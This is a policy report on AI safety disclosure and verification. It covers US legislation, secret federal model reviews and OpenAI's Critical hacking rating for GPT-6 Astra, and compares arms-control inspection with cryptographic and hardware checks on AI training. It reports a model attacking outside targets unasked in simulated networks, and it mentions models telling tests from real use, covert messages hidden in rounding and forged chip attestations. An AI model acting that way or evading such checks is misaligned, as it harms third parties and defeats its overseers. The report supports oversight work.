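According to Lee and Hedlin, no federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Bills in Congress would change this. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026 for developers above the same 10<sup>26</sup> threshold. The original version would have stopped states from adding their own rules on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would leave stricter state laws in place.

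Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would require public reports on new models and incident reports to the Commerce Department, and it would override some of the state laws. Democrats will control both houses of the new Congress, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain because the president is a Republican.

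For now the federal government relies on voluntary testing. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking companies to let agencies examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier draft asked for 90 days. A classified benchmark decides which models the order covers, and the National Security Agency sets the threshold. The secrecy avoids telling rivals exactly which abilities most worry American officials, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether a given model should have been reviewed.

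The administration finished the framework for these reviews by the start of August and has kept it confidential. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials would not say who had seen it. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or even say who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. So when a new model goes on sale, buyers can't tell whether federal testers found it safe or never saw it.

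Keeping the framework confidential also puts small developers at a disadvantage, because they can't prepare for a test whose standards they haven't read. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview that big companies received, and that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wants the framework published. Rivals of the United States would learn something from the text, but it may not stay secret anyway, because the companies that have read it employ thousands of people.

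The Commerce Department's testing centre, which published a comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones in 2025, has stopped publishing its research. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* instead attributes the halt to gaps in leadership and a change in oversight, with staff reporting informally to a White House office. Both explanations rest on second-hand reports, and they could both be true. The centre is also small, with estimates of its annual budget at $10 million and $15 million, compared with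 nearly $90 million for its British counterpart.

Some of CAISSI's work is still published. In October the company Scale AI released DualChem, a test developed with CAISSI that has 600 questions on chemistry where harmless and dangerous uses overlap. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that about 30 leading models answered accurately about half the time, and the best about two-thirds of the time. Scale published the scores but withheld the test data so that developers couldn't train on it, which is close to what a security censor would have wanted.

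On 29 September 2026, Trump signed a White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Lee and Hedlin write that it commits the companies to finding and fixing safety problems but sets no deadlines and doesn't require them to notify a regulator. A new Super Intelligence Force is working on ways for the government to receive reports of breaches and attacks. The force isn't a regulator, so another body would have to make its recommendations binding.

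Even close allies may have to wait for access to new American AI models. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* relays a Politico report that the White House asked both companies not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them. An unnamed official said the US government wanted to secure American systems first. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, whose director wrote that no organisation outside the United States had access to it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The British institute needs the companies' consent to get access, but the European Commission does not, at least for models on sale in Europe. An American developer could therefore one day face a European demand for access to a model that the US government has asked it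 not to share abroad.

### What OpenAI published about Astra

OpenAI faced these pressures when it had something dangerous to report about its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026 it said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached "Critical", the highest level on its internal risk scale, in hacking. On 1 September it confirmed in a post called *Path to Astra* that the model was its first at that level. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full abilities.

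OpenAI disclosed the danger rating but withheld the methods. Because the company had already published its risk scale, anyone could translate the rating into an ability. In the 2025 version of the scale, one way for a model to count as Critical was to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. A rival who read both documents learned that OpenAI believed this ability was within reach, roughly when, and whose weights would be worth stealing. California now requires every large developer to publish how it defines such thresholds.

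It did not learn how OpenAI trained the model or which flaws the model had found. This division between what was disclosed and what was kept secret is sensible by the tests Green and Long proposed for military secrets, since a rival can quickly repair a flaw it knows about. Early notice also gave hospitals, banks and software firms a reason to repair their systems sooner.

The public had more trouble judging the rating. A company might set it too high out of caution or to impress customers, and anyone testing the public version would mostly have met refusals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had submitted Astra for federal review and called the process "productive", but neither he nor the government published any results. The independent evidence came from Britain's AI Security Institute, which reported on 28 September on a pre-release version whose hacking safeguards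 OpenAI had switched off. In 29.2% of runs in a simulated network, the model attacked outside targets by tampering with software they relied on, though nobody had asked it to attack them. An earlier OpenAI model did so in 6.3% of runs.

That finding would help a foreign government compare Astra with its own models, but it contains no instructions for an attack. It also gave customers information they couldn't have found themselves. If Washington's request for first access had applied and the American review had dragged on, customers might have bought the model without knowing about the finding.

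### Do published risk reports guide adversaries?

People who want less publication argue that an enemy can learn from a risk report which abilities to pursue and which safeguards to attack. The Smyth Report and the American books on airborne germs gave Soviet scientists a direction, as earlier sections described. The clearest recent evidence comes from a Chinese rule on software flaws. Since September 2021, companies have had to report newly found flaws in their products to China's industry ministry within 48 hours. In 2022 Microsoft noted that China-based hackers were using more previously unknown flaws, and judged that the increase probably reflected the rule's first full year. Microsoft couldn't see inside the ministry, and it has a reputation to protect when its products are breached. Still, the safety law gave a current list of weaknesses to a state that also runs hackers.

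How the lesson applies to AI depends on how detailed a disclosure is. An attacker could immediately use a list of unrepaired flaws or a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, but not a statement that the model scored above its developer's threshold. The state laws mostly require summaries like that statement and let developers redact the details an attacker could use. Their weakest point is the duty to describe how a developer protects unreleased weights, because a frank description would help thieves, and citizens would learn hardly anything from one vague enough to be safe.

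Secrecy may also help only for a short time. The White House official's reason for testing at home first was to secure American systems before sharing a model. That work eventually ends, so it justifies delaying most findings by weeks, but not withholding results permanently or keeping the review's rules secret.

### When the public can't check

The opposing argument is that secrecy removes the only control ordinary people have. Transformer's 2025 article *We need to know what's happening with AI* argued that without binding regulation, "transparency is the only viable check on AI companies' practices". It cited Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before any safety results, and OpenAI's release of GPT-4.1 without a system card. Outsiders noticed both omissions because the companies had been publishing such documents until then. Nobody has to announce a federal test today, so outsiders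 couldn't notice if one were missing.

Transformer also describes how an independent analyst examined the biological weapons tests that OpenAI published for o1-preview and concluded that they were too weak to show whether the model met the company's own definition of high risk. OpenAI's staff could have found this out, but they had a product to release. A reviewer doing classified work might find it too, but could not tell the public if the company ignored the advice.

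"Only" was too strong even then, and it is less accurate now. California's regulator receives confidential reports, the European Commission can demand documents, and American agencies test some models. These are real checks that don't depend on publication, but they have weaknesses the public can't see. Critics quoted by Head Topics fear that the White House could mute CAISI's findings to favour the industry. They offer no example, and could hardly find one while the results are unpublished. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI systems on "institutional faith" without verifiable evidence.

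Stopping publication also has a strategic downside. The 2025 comparison gave foreign buyers a reason to doubt DeepSeek, and outsiders could repeat the part that used public benchmarks. If American agencies now find that a Chinese model is unsafe and keep the result to themselves, they can't warn foreign buyers with it. Publishing only the findings that embarrass China would give other governments reason to discount those findings.

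Outsiders see least of how governments use AI, because the American state laws exclude lawful federal activity and the European law excludes purely military systems. For *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) screened 79,954 research records for evaluations of AI in diplomacy, sanctions, crisis response and war, and found 12 papers. They relied mostly on titles and abstracts, so they may have missed some, and their search could not include classified studies. They argue that governments don't want to reveal where they use AI, and that the companies supplying it don't want to publicise its failures.

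## Can a state prove what it did with its computers without showing the work?

Regulators protect company secrets mainly by promising to keep them, but a state can't rely on a rival's promise. Physicists and cryptographers have therefore looked for checks whose results a verifier can trust without learning the secret. They first worked on checks for nuclear warheads, and several methods proposed for AI are similar.

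### Checking a warhead without looking inside

If a treaty required states to dismantle warheads, inspectors would have to confirm that each warhead was real. Otherwise a state could dismantle fakes and keep its real warheads. But the measurements that identify a warhead also reveal its design, which could help a rival improve its defences. According to *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018), the fear of revealing designs has kept such checks out of use for more than fifty years. By the paper's criteria, a method must accept real warheads, reject fakes and keep the design secret.

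An *information barrier* takes a measurement, keeps it secret, and shows only the conclusion. A sealed box holds a radiation detector and a computer, which compares the reading with agreed features, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and lights a green or red lamp. British and Norwegian laboratories have built prototypes. Neither side trusts the box, because the host fears that it stores the reading and the inspectors fear that the host has rigged the lamp.

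Nobody can fully inspect the microscopic circuits of a modern digital chip, even after opening the box. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) therefore tested a barrier made of analog parts, which are easier to examine. It compared a sample of highly enriched uranium with a fake made of depleted uranium and rejected the fake with high confidence.

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed in *Nature* a warhead check that produces no secret readings. It compares a warhead with a template, another warhead that both sides accept as real. Before the test, the host secretly gives each neutron detector a starting count. Where the real design lets 300 neutrons through, the host loads 700, and where it lets 450 through, 550. Every detector behind a real warhead then reads about 1,000, so the inspector learns nothing about the design. A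 fake that let 400 neutrons through at the first point would give a reading of 1,100 there.

The host could cheat by loading counts that fit the fake. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector decides at random which set goes behind the template. A rigged set has an even chance of being placed behind the template, where it would expose the host. After ten rounds, a cheating host has about a one in a thousand chance of escaping detection.

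Sébastien Philippe and colleagues tested the idea in 2016 on arrangements of metal cubes, and a group at MIT tested a related method in 2018 on stand-ins containing uranium. These experiments showed that the physics works. But according to the neutron-beam paper, no state has yet tried to confirm the dismantling of warheads under an agreement with another state.

Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could tell missile types apart by the neutrons each gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no comparable measurement shows whether an AI system will cause harm. AI is easier to check in one respect, because a training run is a series of calculations that anyone with the same data, code and starting point can repeat.

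### Six layers

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, and think a full version of any one of them could verify compliance on its own. An earlier section covered three of them (whistleblowers, interviews and espionage). The other three are technical layers, namely security features built into AI chips, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors such as power meters combined with re-running some of the work. All six are meant for rules on large projects, which use thousands of chips for months.

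Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but they expect that states could get around the technical layers of verification until engineers make substantial progress. They based their assessment on published work and 18 expert interviews.

They also separate two questions about declared work: whether the state trained the model the way it claims, and whether the model meets the agreed rule, for example by scoring below a limit on a test of dangerous knowledge. The methods below mostly address the first question.

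### Fingerprints

Nearly every technical method starts with a *hash*, a short fingerprint that a public formula computes from a file. A common formula turns any file, from a sentence to a terabyte of model weights, into a 256-bit fingerprint. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows how to reconstruct a file from its fingerprint or build a second file with the same fingerprint.

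During training, the prover gives the verifier fingerprints of its data, its code and intermediate versions of the model. If the prover later has to show one of these files, the verifier recomputes the fingerprint to confirm that nobody has changed the file. A matching fingerprint doesn't prove that the file was genuine in the first place.

Making fingerprints takes very little computation, but keeping the files can be expensive. An intermediate version of a model with a trillion parameters, including the extra numbers needed to resume training, might take up 10 terabytes. The prover would need 100 petabytes to keep 10,000 of these, while the verifier could store their fingerprints in 320 kilobytes.

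A fingerprint leaks information when the verifier can guess the file. A rival that suspects a model was trained on a certain book can fingerprint its own copy and look for a match. *Training Witnesses* (2026) presents a public leaderboard that does something similar on purpose. The leaderboard checks training runs as they happen, compares fingerprints of the data with a collection of known texts, and displays the source of any match. That is useful for a public ranking, but between rivals it would show each side what the other's models were trained on. The prover can prevent such guessing by adding a secret random number to each file before fingerprinting it, but then the verifier can no longer search for banned data by itself.

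Fingerprints could also protect a list of sites. A state could hand over 100 fingerprints, each made from one address and a secret number, and reveal only the three addresses that the verifier picks for inspection. The verifier would know that the state had fixed the list in advance, but would not learn the other 97 addresses. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) cites a similar proposal by nuclear researchers for a "cryptographic escrow" for warhead declarations. The method would help less with large data centres, since satellites can find those anyway.

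### Re-running a sample

Inspectors can't reconstruct a training run from the finished model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports that statistical tests can't reliably show whether a developer trained a large model on a particular record. It credits research on "proof of learning" with the idea of collecting evidence during training instead.

The prover divides the training run into segments and hands over fingerprints of the model at the start and end of each one. The two sides then choose some segments at random. The prover brings the data, code and starting model for those segments to a small computing centre that both sides guard, where computers repeat the work and compare the result with the fingerprint from the end of the segment. The only information that leaves the centre is whether the check passed or failed.

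If a share *f* of the segments is false, checking *n* of them finds at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. When 1% are false, 300 checks miss them all with probability 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%, so they find at least one 95% of the time. For a run with a million segments:

| Share of segments that are false | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
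|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 30,000 |

The number of checks needed barely depends on the length of the run. If a run on 100,000 chips is divided into 10,000 segments, checking 300 of them means repeating 3% of the work, which 3,000 chips could do in the time the original run took. If the same run were divided into a million shorter segments, 30 chips would be enough, but the prover would have to save a hundred times as many intermediate versions.

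Deterrence takes fewer checks than proof. In the earlier example of a prover weighing whether to cheat, a 25% chance of detection was enough to deter cheating. If 1% of the segments are false, 29 checks give that chance.

A state that needs to falsify only a few segments, perhaps to hide a small amount of forbidden data, will probably get past sampling. Sampling also can't find undeclared work, on hidden chips or elsewhere. Even a genuine segment can mislead inspectors, because the state could write code and data that look harmless in small pieces. Baker and colleagues list detecting such material as an unsolved problem. The segments must also be drawn after the state has handed over its fingerprints, or the state could falsify only the segments that nobody will check.

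Rounding also makes checking difficult, because chips keep only a few digits of each number and the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If the chip adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Repeating a training run can therefore produce a slightly different model, even if no one cheats. If the verifier accepts small differences, someone can cheat within that margin, and researchers have described how to smuggle out secret messages this way.

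*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes software that reproduces every rounding decision of a graphics chip on an ordinary processor. The paper concludes that a verifier who knows the key settings can match a finished model's answers exactly. Verifying training on thousands of chips at once would be harder.

No pair of rival states has built such a shared centre, and the centre would itself be a security problem. It would hold pieces of each side's most valuable code and models, and each government would worry that the other had hidden a recording device there. The theft from the European Medicines Agency showed how attractive such a collection can be to thieves.

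### Watching the cables and the power meter

A verifier also has to confirm that a known data centre did only its declared work. Large training runs need constant communication between chips, so one approach is to tap the cables between them.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper on checks between rival states, proposes equipment that could quickly be added to existing data centres. Taps record the traffic, and the verifier receives signed fingerprints of it. A secure environment then re-runs a random part of the work and checks whether it produces the same traffic. Several machines under physical guard repeat the same calculations and compare their results, so the verifier doesn't have to trust one special chip.

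*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops the recording step and describes the resulting records as raw evidence, which still needs checking. Another of Baker and colleagues' open problems is how to tell from the traffic alone whether a cluster ran only its declared job. Taps can also miss a small job that runs inside one machine. Even encrypted records reveal how much data moved and when.

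Power meters are simpler and reveal less. The verifier estimates how much electricity the declared work should have used and compares that with the meter reading. But the same reading can result from different mixtures of declared and hidden work. If the estimate is accurate only to within 5%, a site with 100,000 chips could hide the work of 5,000. In a year, at 35% of full speed, those 5,000 chips could perform about 5.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, just over half of California's threshold.

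*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) shows how a verifier can reduce the amount of covert computing that power readings could miss. The verifier can check which number format the chips used, and re-run some of the declared work on its own hardware to measure how much power it takes. The paper's measurements come from a few Nvidia A100s, an older chip, so they don't establish how accurate the method would be for a whole data centre.

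### Chips that sign a record of their work

An *attestation* is a signed record of what a machine did. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the chip loads a program, it computes the program's fingerprint and signs it with the key. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's public records and learns that a genuine chip ran that exact program. If both sides have read the program and know that it outputs only a total, the verifier can trust the total without seeing the data.

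Chips with such features are already on sale. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains that these chips set aside a protected area for private work and keep sensitive data encrypted outside it. Cloud customers use them to hide data from the company that runs the servers.

The protected areas of chips would be harder to secure under a treaty, because a state that wants to cheat owns the building and can take the chips to a laboratory. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from these areas by observing timing, memory use or patterns in encrypted data. *OVIG* (2026) cites an attack published in 2025 that recovered the data a protected neural network was processing. Other researchers showed in 2025 that they could use cheap equipment to read the traffic between a processor and its memory, and recover the keys that sign attestations. A state with such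 a key could sign a record of work that never took place.

The verifier must also trust the manufacturer. Beijing would have to trust signatures from Nvidia, an American company, and Washington would have to trust signatures from Huawei. The warhead inspectors had the same problem with digital circuits, on a much smaller scale.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a plan that requires less of the chip. An auditor would send puzzles to random chips, and a chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. Each puzzle shows only whether one chip was in use, but puzzles sent to 400 random chips would show how busy a site was to within about five percentage points. How busy a site keeps its chips is a measure of engineering skill, which a declaration of compute alone leaves uncertain.

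The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that the computing power needed for leading models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, which is one reason to build controls into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most ambitious version. A second processor would sit between each AI chip and everything it connects to, inside a case that erases its keys if anyone opens it. The processors would combine their records to support a claim such as "this model was trained with less than *X* total FLOP", without revealing the exact number. All designs would be public so that both sides could examine them.

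Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version will work, but expect early versions to compromise on security. The case would have to withstand tampering in a state's laboratories, both sides would have to monitor the factories, and chips already in use may need replacing.

The processor could also enforce rules, for example by stopping any run that exceeds an agreed size. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips might stop working unless they receive a software update every three months or so. That would create a new strategic weakness, because if each update needed both governments' approval, either one could shut down the other's data centres by withholding it. A state could avoid this by accepting processors that only report.

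### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A *zero-knowledge proof* is a cryptographic method of proving a statement while revealing nothing else. Like the warhead test, it relies on questions that the prover can't predict. The prover records every step of a calculation, disguises the values with random numbers and hands over a cryptographic fingerprint of the disguised record. The verifier then asks random questions that only a correct calculation can consistently satisfy, and the disguise keeps the answers from revealing anything else. If a cheating prover had a 50% chance of passing each question, its chance of passing 40 would be about one in a trillion.

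Such a proof could show that a model with a certain fingerprint scored below a limit on an automated test. It would cover every step without requiring a shared building or a trusted chip maker.

The obstacle is the time such proofs take to produce. Haochen Sun and colleagues reported in 2024 that they could prove a single pass through a language model with 13 billion parameters in just under 15 minutes. Proving training is harder. That year, Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues proved the training of an image model with 10 million parameters, and the proof took about 15 minutes for each step on 16 pictures. A graphics chip normally performs such a step in a fraction of a second. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, about 67,000 times as many as that image model.

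Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, avoid most of the computation that a full proof requires by proving less. The prover makes a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's internal values, and the verifier checks a few random paths through them. This was much faster than full proofs in tests on an image model and on Llama-2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. But the verifier sees the values it checks, so the method isn't zero-knowledge unless the prover adds a further proof to hide them. The method also assumes that different models produce clearly different internal values, and Anchuri and colleagues warn that a cheating prover might train a second model to imitate the first one's values.

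Even with a full zero-knowledge proof, an observer can learn something from the information around the proof. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial chatbots, lists what an observer would still see, including the length of each answer, the length of the model's hidden reasoning, the timing and the dates of model updates. Customers can see most of this already. The design deliberately leaves out any running count of requests, because a customer could use it to estimate total traffic, as Allied statisticians used serial numbers to estimate German tank production.

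| Method | What it can prove | What it still reveals | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints | Nobody has changed a file | Number and timing of files, and any contents the verifier can guess | In everyday use |
| Re-running samples | Declared segments took place as described | A pass or a fail, if the shared centre is secure | Research tests |
| Taps and power meters | A known site's activity roughly matches its declaration | Volume and timing of traffic, power use | Designs and small experiments |
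| Attestation | A genuine chip ran a particular program | The program's fingerprint and the time | On sale, with known weaknesses |
| Guarantee processors | A claim about many chips, such as a compute limit | In principle, only the claim | Proposed |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Every step of a calculation is correct | The claim, plus sizes and timing | Shown for small models and single answers |

Specialists disagree about how much weight to give the last column. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks the new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or firms to expose their secrets. In May 2026, over a hundred researchers and engineers met to compare these methods, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*. The field has many prototypes, but none has yet been tested against a hostile intelligence service under a real agreement.

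### Questions that a computer can't answer

Zero-knowledge proofs deal with calculations, but many safety questions also need human judgment. For example, a chemist may have to decide whether a model's answers would help someone make a nerve agent. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız prove in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (October 2026) that no method can protect the prover's secrets in all checks that depend on such an outside judgment or on a laboratory measurement.

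The argument uses a table that can be pictured as a list of drug designs. Each row is a secret design, each column is a test, and each cell is a random pass or fail. The prover claims to know a design that passes every test. With 20 tests and about a million designs, one design on average passes them all, and there is a 37% chance that none does. To look up a cell, the verifier has to name the row, which means knowing the design. A verifier that looks at the prover's row therefore learns the secret, and one that never looks can't distinguish an honest prover from one that picked a row at random and pretended that every cell was a pass.

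The proof holds even if the verifier is allowed to learn part of the secret, as long as it can't recover a whole working design. It also covers debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. But it doesn't rule out private checks of particular questions, and it doesn't affect checks that are pure calculation, such as checking a run's total computing power. The proof assumes that test results are random and unrelated, which isn't true in real chemistry.

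Chiesa and colleagues also found a workaround, in which the chemist signs each answer with a secret key. The prover can then show in zero knowledge that it holds genuine signed answers that support its claim, and the verifier never sees the questions. But the chemist does see them, and both sides must trust the chemist to be honest and discreet. Washington and Beijing would therefore again need a third party that both accept, which Petrie and colleagues wanted their hardware to replace.

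### Small leaks that add up

A verifier that gets only yes-or-no answers can still work out how much computation a run used if it can choose its questions. Suppose a state will confirm whether a run used less computation than whatever amount the verifier names, and the verifier knows only that the total lies between 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Each answer can halve the remaining range on a logarithmic scale, so ten answers would fix the total to within 1%. If the agreement sets the limit in advance and allows one question per run, the verifier learns only whether the run was below that limit.

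*Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) calculated the minimum leak for a different kind of test, which determines whether a person wrote a text. Any useful test must give the verifier some information. If the verifier starts out undecided and the test wrongly accepts 5.8% of fakes, each decision must reveal at least 0.81 bits, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. In a routine check, where the verifier is already 95% sure that the other side is complying, a perfect test reveals only about 0.29 bits on average.

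Open-ended questions are riskier. In *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), an AI auditor works inside the protected area of a chip, reads private code and answers the verifier's questions about it. Limiting the questions keeps the leak to about 80 bits per session, or ten letters of plain text. That is tiny compared with a model's weights, but a total chip count takes only about 20 bits, so one session could reveal several such figures. A thousand sessions could reveal ten thousand letters, or several pages of code. For harder questions, the auditor sends some of the material to a commercial AI model outside the chip, which the paper describes as a large compromise. A Chinese laboratory would be unlikely to accept this if an American company owned the model.

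These calculations cover only what comes through the agreed channel. The six-task study Daley cites both measured and reduced leakage, and he wants future tests to include asking repeated questions and combining the answers with other data.

### When a check fails

A failed check doesn't prove that anyone cheated. If one segment in a thousand is wrong, 300 checks have a 26% chance of finding a failure, whether the cause is an innocent fault or cheating. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that treating every bug as a violation would quickly destroy an agreement, while excusing every failure as a malfunction would weaken deterrence. It recommends testing the system beforehand to learn which faults are common, and agreeing on a series of further disclosures that ends in a finding of error or cheating.

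Some of those steps could be fairly mild. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that laboratories keep records of important work and show selected ones to inspectors on request, much as chemical plants do under the chemical weapons ban. Inspectors could also test the finished model for abilities that its declared training doesn't explain. But researchers can't yet reliably predict what abilities a given amount of training will produce, and models are increasingly able to distinguish tests from ordinary use.

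Later steps would have to expose more, such as the failed segment, its data or the engineers who wrote the code. An honest state whose machines had malfunctioned might then have to reveal the secrets that the method was designed to protect. A rival could also dispute results it knew to be sound in order to see more.

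## What rules can limit what a disclosure gives away?

Governments can protect their secrets without waiting for better cryptography by agreeing on how much inspectors see, how precise a report is, when it arrives and who reads it. Negotiators have tried such rules for chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles. Whatever protected one side's secrets always left the other side with more doubt.

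### Managed access, hour by hour

The 1997 chemical weapons ban lets a member accuse another of cheating and demand a *challenge inspection* of a suspect site. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* reproduces the rules, which are the most detailed treaty version of managed access. The accuser sends its evidence to the OPCW, the treaty's inspectorate, which picks a team with no nationals of either country. If the host has never declared the site, the deadlines count from the team's arrival in the country.

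| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The host learns which site the inspectors want to see |
| By hour 12 | The host starts recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| By hour 24 | The host accepts the perimeter the accuser drew, or proposes a wider one around it |
| By hour 36 | The host brings the team to the perimeter, where inspectors start watching the exits |
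| For up to 72 hours after that | The two sides negotiate the perimeter; if they fail, the host's version stands |
| By hour 108 | The host lets the team inside |
| The next 84 hours | The team inspects, and can stay longer only if the host agrees |

Inside, the host may remove papers, switch off computers and put shrouds over equipment. It may let inspectors test samples only for banned chemicals, so that the results don't reveal a company's recipe. It may also insist on *random selective access*, where inspectors can enter only a set number of buildings but choose which ones. Suppose a site has 40 buildings and one hides a weapons laboratory. If the host opens eight, the inspectors have a 20% chance of picking the right one. It would have to open ten to reach the 25% that was enough to deter cheating in the earlier example.

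A host that covers something must make every reasonable effort to show that the covered item is unrelated to the accusation. It might lift part of the shroud or let an inspector look in from the doorway. The inspection team's report must also assess how much access the host gave and whether it was enough. A refusal therefore now goes on record, which partly answers David Kelly's complaint about the visits to Russia, that managed access fails without a cooperative host.

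Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors may not look for unrelated information or keep it if they find it, and the host can ask the OPCW to leave confidential details out of the final report. The confidentiality annex binds members as strongly as the treaty's articles, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis*.

The verifier still gets a map of the site, a record of traffic, a yes-or-no result on banned chemicals, and a fair idea of what the host considers sensitive, which might interest a spy more than the test results. The accusing state can also send an observer, who may talk to that state's embassy throughout the inspection.

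The rules that protect a host's secrets during a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention also delay inspectors. The host can have five days between learning which site it must open and letting anyone in. Inspectors may check lorries leaving the site, but not people or their private cars. At an AI site, inspectors following these rules would catch an operator removing racks of chips but miss an engineer leaving with a copy of the model's weights in a pocket. Nobody knows how well the rules work even for chemicals, because no state has demanded a challenge inspection. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, called it "uncharted territory".

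### The biological protocol of 2001

Diplomats spent six and a half years trying to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected their draft. Its negotiator, Mahley, argued in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) that harmless-looking facts about a biological plant can be valuable secrets. The plant's capacity shows how large its market is, and the arrangement of its equipment may show how it keeps costs down. A company would have to hide a great deal and still couldn't be sure what visitors had worked out. Hiding so much could also make the company look guilty, and it could then clear its name only by revealing the secrets.

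Mahley thought the chemical treaty had an easier task. The ingredients of chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive, so companies make them in a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment, and an undeclared plant is suspicious in itself. He estimated that the United States alone had thousands of relevant biological facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, and which ones were relevant kept changing. Under the draft, verifiers would have received a list of only some of these facilities and visited a random sample of those listed, with most visits going to the countries least likely to be cheating.

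Confidentiality was only part of the reason the protocol failed. Mahley also claimed that even the most intrusive inspections possible would not have produced reliable information. If he was right, better protection for secrets would not have saved the protocol. Ward (2004) argued in *The BWC Protocol* that the talks would have reached a dead end anyway. Russia wanted to define permitted quantities of germs and to bar evidence from defectors, and Iran, India, Pakistan and China wanted to replace national export controls with rules that would have made it hard to refuse a sale. American motives are also open to question, since the New York Times revealed secret American biodefence projects about six weeks after the United States rejected the protocol.

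Others thought an imperfect protocol was better than none. Two weeks before the United States rejected the draft, former American ambassador Leonard argued at a congressional hearing that completing the protocol would make the country safer, according to the introduction to Mahley's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001). Rissanen pointed out in *United States Rejects Protocol* (2001) that Washington had rejected both the draft and further negotiations on such an agreement.

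Large AI computing sites resemble chemical plants because there are few of them and they need unusual amounts of power and cooling. AI research resembles biology because small teams can do much of it almost anywhere. Managed access therefore suits inspecting sites better than policing research.

Governments could reduce the suspicion that Mahley worried about by agreeing beforehand on what every site covers, so that covering those things reveals nothing about a particular site. American declarations under the chemical treaty already work this way. *Testimony of The Honorable R. Roger Majak*, given to Congress, explains that the answers to certain questions automatically count as confidential, whichever company gives them. However, a cheat can also hide things under the standard covers.

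### One missile flight a year

The 1991 START treaty required the United States and Russia to exchange recordings of telemetry from nearly all their missile test flights, because analysts needed them to check limits such as the weight a missile could carry. New START, signed in 2010, didn't limit new types of missile, so neither side needed telemetry to check compliance, according to *New START Treaty and Telemetry* (2010), a fact sheet from the State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation. They still agreed to exchange some in the interest of openness.

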